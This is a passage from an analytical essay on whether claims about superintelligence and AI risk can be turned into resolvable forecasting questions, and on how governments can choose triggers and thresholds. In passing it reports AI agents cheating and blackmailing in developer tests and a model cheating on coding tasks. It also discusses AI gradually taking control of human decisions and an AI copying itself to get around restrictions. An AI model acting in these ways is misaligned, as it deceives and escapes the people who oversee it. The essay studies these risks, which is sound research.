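If governments pause AI development in 2027 and nothing terrible follows, supporters will say the pause worked and opponents will say it was unnecessary. Survival is poor evidence for either side. If the pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, for example, humanity would survive in 95 of 100 futures with the pause and in 90 without it, so survival would be likely either way.

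One way to write a question about what would have happened otherwise is to ask people for their judgment afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues' set includes a survey of alignment leaders about safety research. Progress counts as minimal if the median leader thinks the research cut the chance of unaligned transformative AI by 10% or less, and if none of the leaders' organizations has won an outstanding paper prize at a major conference. The survey yields a number, but the leaders can't observe what would have happened without the research any better than anyone else can.

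Researchers can instead test whether people are good at this kind of judgment. Because nobody can re-run real history, IARPA's FOCUS program had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does the same with language models. In one test, a simulated disease spreads among 5,000 people for 20 days. The model reads a report on the outbreak and forecasts the number of new infections if some of the population is vaccinated on day 21. The researchers then run the epidemic forward 1,000 times for each level of vaccination to measure the vaccine's effect. All 23 ranked models did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to be more accurate.

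A forecaster with a good record in such simulations deserves some trust on the effects of a pause. But epidemiologists have well-tested equations for how diseases spread, and nobody has anything comparable for laboratories, governments and future AI systems. It is still impossible, even in principle, to observe whether a particular pause lowered the risk.

### Losing control by degrees

Many people worry less about sudden extinction than about humans gradually losing their say over what happens. One expert whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own lives in some administrative domain, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

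| What AI systems restrict | Share affected | For at least |
|---|---|---|
| Access to money | 1% of people, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year |
| Voting in a national election | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One election |
| Travel | More than 3% of residents | 3 months |
| Legal use of the internet | More than 10% of people | 3 months |
| Certain housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | 1 year |

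The numbers make the question checkable, but they leave out the inadequate response, and ordinary fraud checks could also meet them. According to the question's notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 on suspicion of financial crime, which is more than 1% of the number of people in Britain. Some people have several accounts and many freezes are short, but the question could resolve yes if software made such decisions and enough of the freezes lasted a year.

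The question could also miss what people fear. If every minister, judge and manager did whatever an AI advised, but everyone kept their savings, vote and passport, none of the thresholds would be met. Another question in the set tries to capture this with a survey in the three richest countries, which asks whether one AI system has more control over the world than the richest country's government. More than 60% of respondents would have to agree, so the question works only if enough people notice the AI's control.

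Human flourishing raises the same difficulty. For a scenario in which the economy explodes while people's lives get worse, the team required three things by 2050:

- world output grows by more than 15% a year for five years, or doubles within two;
- at least two large surveys show Europeans' wellbeing at least 30% below its 2022 level;
- depression or anxiety, addiction, suicide or violence passes a set level.

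An AI that kept everyone contented and dependent would look like a success. Some people would consider it one, and no survey could show that they were wrong.

With more work, we could add indicators that catch more kinds of lost control. But two people can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether humanity has lost something important. They can write one person's standard into the question, but the answer will then settle the matter only by that standard. If the claim is also that the loss is permanent, judges can confirm on the closing date only that it has lasted so far.

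### Work that no judge can assess

An AI may become so good that no human can tell how good it is. People can still judge its work in fields where they can recognize success. Chess programs play far better than any person, but a beginner can see who won, and anyone with a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct without following it. But a new constitution or a fifty-year plan for a city takes decades to show whether it has succeeded, and until then people can only offer opinions about it.

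Judges' mistakes could produce the wrong answer to the draft question for the two-year claim, because the question allows a superintelligent system to lose no more than six of 250 contests in a field. Suppose the system's work is better every time, but each of the three judges recognizes this only 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong in 2.8% of contests, so the system will lose seven on average. It will have about a 45% chance of passing in any one field and less than a 1% chance of passing in at least nine of the ten.

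With five judges, the same system would lose only about two contests per field. The organizers could also measure the judges' error rate by slipping in pairs of results whose relative quality they already know, but they can prepare such pairs only up to their own level. Beyond that level, they would need AI judges and would have to know whether those judges were honest. In fields where results can't be tested, this is the same obstacle as for alignment.

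### Forecasts that change the outcome

Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip became a target for the semiconductor industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew that they would fall behind if they failed to keep pace with it. Forecasts of AGI may work the same way, by attracting money and talent. Warnings can instead lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Karger and colleagues remark that it would be poor form to celebrate predicting a preventable train wreck.

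Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose that a government will act if the published chance of a catastrophe is 20% or more, and that the risk is 30% if it does nothing and 5% if it acts. Any forecast below 20% will be too low, and any forecast of 20% or above will be too high. An accurate forecast can exist if the government responds gradually. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast lowers a 30% risk by half a point, a forecast of 20% lowers the risk to exactly 20%.

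Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, such as 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. The difference between them measures the effect of government action only if nothing else influences both the government's decision and the risk. Forecasters can also keep their forecasts sealed until the question closes, but then they warn nobody. Betting also gives people a reason to influence the outcome. If two people bet $100 on whether AI development will be banned, one has a reason to campaign for the ban and the other against it.

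This obstacle is mostly a matter of effort, because conditional forecasts can still convey the warning and be scored. However, they don't give a single number for what will happen.

### Whether AGI is one thing

Some critics think that no definition of AGI will ever work, because there is nothing definite to define. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast it with the atomic bomb, where an explosion left no doubt that the builders had succeeded. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and reject each:

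- Effects on the world, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. These depend as much on what society allows as on the AI. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on people.
- Inner workings, such as true understanding. Nobody has a reliable way to observe these.
- Test scores. Developers can train for the test without making the system useful.

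They conclude that people will be able to recognize AGI only in retrospect, after seeing what it did to the world.

Sarma and colleagues reply that "performs every task at the level of a human expert" is a coherent definition even if AI improves unevenly. It means that the AI has to reach that level even in its weakest field. But they accept that unevenness makes progress hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They also consider that researchers may not yet share standards for what counts as evidence about intelligence, in which case more data might not settle the dispute.

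The reply saves the definition, but if the last field in which AI surpasses humans is an obscure one, the date when that happens won't matter much. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends naming the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything and explaining why it would. One milestone she suggests is fully automated AI research. The first half of the two-year claim already names a specific milestone. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that automated research would lead to unlimited acceleration, but they say they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for it.

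Their objection can itself become a forecasting question. A writer could take five published definitions of AGI and ask how many years will pass between AI meeting one of them and meeting all five. If the gap were under a year, treating AGI as one threshold would have done little harm, but if it were decades, the critics would be right. Replacing one vague question with several exact ones takes only effort, and all it gives up is a single arrival date for AGI, which may never have existed.

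### Claims that only looked resistant

Some claims that once seemed untestable have since been at least partly settled by new evidence.

| Claim | What seemed to be missing | What settled part of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research inside AI companies | Outsiders had no access to the evidence | METR's staff worked inside Anthropic and estimated the speed-up |
| Language models can't come up with the new ideas that great mathematical problems require | A test for new ideas | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
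| AI agents will deceive the people they work for | Settings in which to observe it | Developers built tests in which agents cheated or blackmailed |

McCaslin and colleagues never wrote resolution rules for a scenario much like the last one, in which ordinary AI agents commonly give deceptive answers and interfere with their operators. They also wrote none for an AI that founds and runs a major company without people, though a first draft of such a question takes only a few sentences. These claims were labeled "cannot be operationalized" only because nobody had operationalized them yet.

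Each answer is narrower than the original claim. A skeptic can still say that the Navier–Stokes proof recombined old ideas, and a test in which an agent blackmails someone doesn't show how often agents do so in ordinary use. The examples are also weak evidence of how often resistant claims are eventually turned into questions, because people notice the ones that were.

One way to tell whether a claim could ever be resolved is to ask what settling it would require. Claims that require access to a company, a better instrument or a clearer word may become resolvable once somebody does the work, but claims that require a second run of history or a witness to human extinction will not.

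### Whether an untestable claim deserves any weight

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because, they argue, it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

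This is a fair demand, but failing to meet it doesn't make a claim false. "Superintelligence built with current methods will be safe" is no easier to test in advance, so anyone who gives untestable claims no weight would have to discard both. Evidence can also support a claim without settling it, if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behavior is distinctly human. Suppose such cheating had a 60% chance of occurring if the alien theory were true and a 50% chance if the human theory were true. Someone who had given the alien theory a 20% chance and the human theory 80% should then raise the alien theory to about 23%. Both sides would learn more if they wrote down such probabilities before the next model came out.

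Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the numbers themselves. A probability can come from past cases, a reliable theory or someone's judgment. They argue that extinction by AI has no comparable cases and no such theory, so the estimates are guesses. They give asteroid risk as an exception. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. A probability for an event that has never happened can therefore be useful if a well-understood chain connects the event to things people can observe, but AI has no chain as good as the one for asteroids.

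They also argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion questions before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score. But this assumes the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, about 80,000 are enough, or about 800 if every event has a true chance below 1%.

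Simulations can supply rare events in large numbers. Lee and colleagues asked 24 language models about a simulated city, and 940 of the questions concerned events with a true chance of 5% or less. The average true chance was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of the gap was inevitable, because Lee and colleagues picked these questions for their low true chances and the models didn't know that. Researchers can still study this kind of exaggeration, but they can't check whether someone who judges rare events in a city well will also judge extinction well.

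*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable, since others can track who has been right about AI progress. Such tracking works for the observable steps toward the final event, but not for the event itself.

Some claims about superintelligence are too dangerous to test by experiment, and theory may not settle them soon. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. It takes no side, and notes that nobody should test the hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. It considers what a mathematical model would need in order to be informative. Among other things, the AI in the model must be able to dismantle nearly anything, and the model must include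 at least one feature that could let the AI get around restrictions, such as the ability to copy itself. For a rigorous answer, experts must also be able to find the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best, which becomes harder with each realistic feature. Current science might therefore be unable to show whether the danger exists.

If so, the lack of a scientific demonstration is only weak evidence that there is no danger, and it is also a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom. Evidence about the parts of an untestable claim can justify giving it a moderate probability, but a forecast of 99% or 0.001% needs much stronger support than anyone has for the final step.

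### What remains of the two-year claim

The draft question for "Once AI can do AI research, superintelligence will follow within two years" still leaves out parts of the claim.

The draft can't show whether automated research would be the cause, since nobody can observe the same two years without it. A company could still test one link by randomly assigning comparable research projects to AI systems and human teams and comparing their progress. That would show whether the AI systems work faster, but not whether their speed led to superintelligence.

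The claim could also come true in a way that leaves nobody to confirm it. Suppose it has a 17% chance, and that in a fifth of the futures where it comes true, the superintelligence kills everyone before the contests are over. Forecasters will receive scores only in the remaining futures, where the claim has about a 14% chance of being true. Reporting 14% therefore gives them the best expected score, even though they believe 17%.

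A high forecast might also lead a government to restrict AI research, which would make the claim fail even if its reasoning was sound. The writer could add a condition that no law or agreement limits the research during the 24 months. If one did, every forecast would be void, so the question would cover only what happens without intervention.

Secrecy is the most practical problem left, and the easiest to classify. Outsiders could establish whether a company has a superintelligent system in its data center if the company gave them enough access.

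## Making decisions when the most important claims cannot be settled

Even if every company opened its data centers to inspectors, the answer to the two-year question might not come until 2034. By then, governments, companies and investors will have made many of their most important decisions about AI. People often have to act without knowing the answer, but wanting an answer that nobody can provide may distort their decisions.

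People tend to focus on whatever has a score. Officials hear a lot about benchmarks because new results come out every few weeks, but progress on many capabilities was a weak crux for both sides of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Predicted dates for AGI also attract attention, although Sarma and colleagues rate them as a less robust signal than trends in computing power and investment.

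People may also treat a claim as settled when only its proxy has been. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter. Every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it. Suppose a minister had promised in 2025 to prepare for superintelligence once AI saturated FrontierMath Tier 4. The preparations would have started in September 2026, though the best models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees. A minister waiting for an effect on GDP would not yet have started.

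Waiting for an answer is also a decision. Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, many of the preparations the RAND review recommends would not be ready in time.

### An informative question that comes too late

Earlier sections measured a question's value by how far its answer would move a forecast. Someone who has to act needs to know how much the answer would improve her choice. This is the question's decision value: the expected loss from her best choice without the answer, minus the expected loss if she can choose after seeing it. (Decision analysts usually call this the value of information, which is easy to confuse with the VOI measured in bits.)

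Suppose an AI system has just passed the research test, and a government gives the two-year claim a 17% chance. Preparing would take a year and cost 10 units. If the claim comes true, the damage will be 100 units without preparation and 40 with it. These numbers are illustrative.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is 0.17 × 100 = 17. If it prepares, its expected loss is 10 + 0.17 × 40 = 16.8. The two losses are nearly equal, so a good question could help a lot with the decision. To be ready before the 24 months end, the government has to decide by month 12.

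After eight months, it will learn whether a company is improving its models at four times the old pace. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, which would raise the claim's probability to 25%. Preparing would then be the better choice, with an expected loss of 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 20. A no would lower the probability to 5%, and doing nothing would then be better, with an expected loss of 5. The average expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, so asking this question reduces the expected loss by 2.8 units.

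The government could also ask whether AI has reached the first two rungs of the ladder on time. There is a 30% chance that the answer will be yes, in which case the claim has a 40% chance of coming true, compared with about 7.1% if the answer is no. The expected loss would be 12.8 if the answer came in time, but it comes in month 16, which is too late.

| Question | Answer comes in | Share of maximum VOI | Decision value if in time | Actual decision value |
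|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a company improving its models at four times the old pace? | Month 8 | 9% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Has AI reached the first two rungs? | Month 16 | 16% | 4.0 | 0 |

The second question is the more informative one, but it is worth nothing to this government.

The zero is based on the assumption that a late start prevents no damage. If preparations begun in month 16 still prevented half as much damage as an earlier start would, waiting for the second answer would give an expected loss of 16.4. That is slightly better than deciding with no information, but 2.4 units worse than acting on the first, less certain answer.

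### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for plausible, serious contingencies that nobody has prepared for yet. In the same way, a government could write separate plans for AGI arriving in 2028, in 2040 or never, then look for the weak points in each.

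This avoids long arguments about whether the chance is 15% or 20%, but it still requires probabilities. In the example, preparing costs 10 units and prevents 60 units of damage if the claim comes true, so it is worthwhile only if the claim has more than about a 17% chance. If it cost 30, the chance would have to be above 50%. A finance ministry with only a list of plausible scenarios can't work out which of these measures is worth buying.

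Probabilities matter much less for cheap measures. If preparing cost 2 units, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 3%. A skeptic who gives the claim 5% and a worrier who gives it 25% should both prepare, without having to settle their disagreement first. The question about the pace of research would also have no decision value, even though it is informative and would be resolved in time, because the government would prepare whatever the answer.

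The RAND review identifies policies that are robust across scenarios, including hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking trends in their abilities, and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. By contrast, aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that it is not.

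Robust policies are the easiest part of the problem. They prepare a government to act, but it still needs a way to decide when to take measures with major downsides, such as restricting the training of new models.

### Choosing a trigger

A government can postpone an expensive step but commit in advance to reconsidering if a specified event occurs. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far off.

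Both examples need resolution criteria. If "several weeks" means at least two, the threshold is 80 working hours. Public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 80 hours in about six months. If the trigger requires 80% success, and the current 80% horizon is about seven hours, reaching the threshold will take a little over a year. If an official omitted the success rate, people could disagree for about seven months about whether the trigger had been met.

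Somebody has to decide what half of AI research means for the second trigger, because AI could write 90% of a company's code and make 10% of the decisions about which experiments to run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish measures of how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures. These steps would help, but most of the evidence that METR found most informative at Anthropic remains secret.

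Setting a trigger earlier leaves more time to prepare but produces more false alarms. In the original example, preparing costs 10 units and prevents 60 units of damage if the claim is true. A false alarm therefore wastes 10 units, while failing to prepare for a real threat loses a net 50, so the government should accept up to five false alarms for every real one. A trigger that has never gone off by mistake is probably set too late. However, officials may stop responding after the second false alarm, which is a reason to attach cheaper actions to the earliest triggers.

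The right balance also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to a model's capabilities before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can follow actual job losses, if the government has already built the system to deliver it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

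They also warn against "trip wires", thresholds that would automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When AI reaches a threshold, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee.

That is a good reason not to make drastic measures automatic. But a promise to "reassess" is easy to keep without doing anything. A government could make a stronger commitment by naming an official who must publish a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of the trigger.

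### Acting on argument alone

No early event will show whether a system much smarter than people would stay safe once people could no longer correct it, so claims like this have no trigger to choose. Some people think the arguments are strong enough to act on anyway. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, want AI companies to slow down now because alignment, security and society's readiness are all inadequate. The limit they discuss has no clear link to tests of dangerous abilities. They are not very worried about this, because such a link would help to decide when to slow down, and they already think companies should.

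Sarma and colleagues point out that this kind of argument can justify almost any spending on precaution if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Premature rules also do harm that is hard to see, such as keeping some research from being pursued and imposing requirements that small companies can't afford to meet. And the claim that we can't rule out disaster supports racing to build superintelligence before a careless rival does just as much as it supports a pause.

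Someone who bases a policy on an argument should say why the argument supports that policy over the opposite one, and what evidence would make her reverse the policy. She has a stronger case for steps she can undo. A six-month delay that proves unnecessary wastes six months, but it may be impossible to recall a dangerous system after its release.

### Rules that depend on a consensus

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong" public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than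 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a signatory.

The first condition is too vague to resolve as written. "Broad" could mean 60% of scientists or 95%, and the scientists could be AI researchers in general or only those who study safety. "Safely" might allow a 1% chance of catastrophe or only a 0.001% chance. A usable version might be: "In two surveys a year apart, at least 90% of a random sample of published AI safety researchers put the chance that the proposed system escapes human control below 0.1%."

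Like the earlier question about aligned AGI, this would settle only what researchers believe. The rule would also give companies a reason to influence the sample. Excluding their employees would reduce that problem but leave out many of the people who know the systems best.

Public support is easier to measure. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quoted polling in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until certain conditions were met, and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The statement doesn't define "strong", but 5% support would hardly qualify.

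The default policy matters more than any of these definitions. If nobody can tell whether a consensus exists, the ban stays in place. If the signatories had instead asked for a ban to begin once there was broad consensus that superintelligence is dangerous, development could have continued under the same uncertainty. A vague condition therefore favors whichever policy applies until someone proves the condition holds. The signatories intend this, because they want developers to bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks delay is the greater danger should object to the default, and better definitions won't change her mind.

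### Rules that depend on a number

Lawmakers have mostly preferred conditions that are easy to check. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An auditor with access to the developer's records can check both figures.

Neither revenue nor training compute is a good measure of danger. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Computing power used to be a better guide. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called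 this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. But better algorithms keep lowering the computing power that a given ability requires, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a measure closer to ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* fragments is

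exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct fragment of text a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers this limit much better than one on computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing power seems to account for much of the recent acceleration. But perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Larsen and colleagues think existing models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher. Such a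 system could start the two-year clock without breaking the limit.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then rapidly improve their models once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

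| Condition | How easy it is to settle | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus on safety | Hard | Closely, if the scientists are right |
| Strong public support | Fairly easy, once "strong" has a number | Loosely |
| Revenue above $500 million | Easy | Very loosely |
| Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Easy with access to records | Loosely, and less each year |
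| A limit on perplexity | Fairly easy with auditors | Better than computing power, but it omits later training |

The table covers only half of Pachocki's proposal, so it makes his limit look like a better compromise than it is. The other half requires somebody to judge whether developers understand and monitor AI well enough to cross a limit, which is nearly as hard as judging whether there is a consensus on safety.

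The EU's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with judgment. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This lets regulators use the threshold for ordinary cases and argue only about the exceptions. It seems better than relying on a threshold or judgment alone, though it works only if regulators learn about the exceptions in time.

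### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

If forecasts help people decide, some decisions should have turned out better because of them. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argues that there are almost no examples. It estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other causes the movement funds have gotten hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria. The essay compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, whose enthusiasts look for problems it might solve. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that even organizations that champion forecasting struggle to use it in their own decisions.

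Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the evidence is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards and had advised senior US national security officials. His clearest public example is the 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. Progress on those benchmarks did little to explain their disagreements about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, these findings helped persuade the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to fund better benchmarks. He thinks it is fair to compare the institute with research groups such as Our World in Data, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure.

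Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had for it, and that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimated progress in AI. He also agreed with a commenter that informing a policy doesn't show that the policy got better. The essay's author replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it.

The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organizations, took a position between the two. In its reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, it agreed that most of the money had been misspent on platforms and research. But it said that it had informed decisions at leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team, and that donors had never properly funded such work.

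The critics are right that the public evidence is thin. One grant program is not much to show for $100 million, and outsiders can't check confidential successes. But the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that forecasts are useless, because officials rarely explain what changed their minds. Sarma and colleagues offer a more specific reason why decisionmakers underuse forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. They recommend asking for the event's probability under each policy she is considering.

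People could settle part of this dispute by treating it as a forecasting question. Before commissioning a forecast, an official would write down what she would do without it. Researchers could then count how often she did something else after seeing the forecast, and randomly withhold some forecasts to see whether her decisions turned out worse without them. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research, wrote in the same discussion that she knew of no randomized trials of whether forecasting is useful, but was working on one.

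### Before acting on a question

Someone who is offered a question about superintelligence, with or without a forecast, can check whether it is worth acting on:

1. What would you do after a yes that you wouldn't do after a no? If nothing, the answer has no decision value for you.
2. Will the answer come while you can still act, allowing for the time that preparation takes?
3. How could the question resolve yes although the claim behind it is false, or no although it is true?
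4. Can whoever settles it see the evidence, and do they gain from either answer?
5. Which policy applies if nobody can settle it?
6. How many false alarms would you accept to avoid one missed warning?
7. Does the forecast tell you what your own action would change, or only what to expect?
8. Which of your main worries does no question cover, and what would you do about it if you had never seen a forecast?
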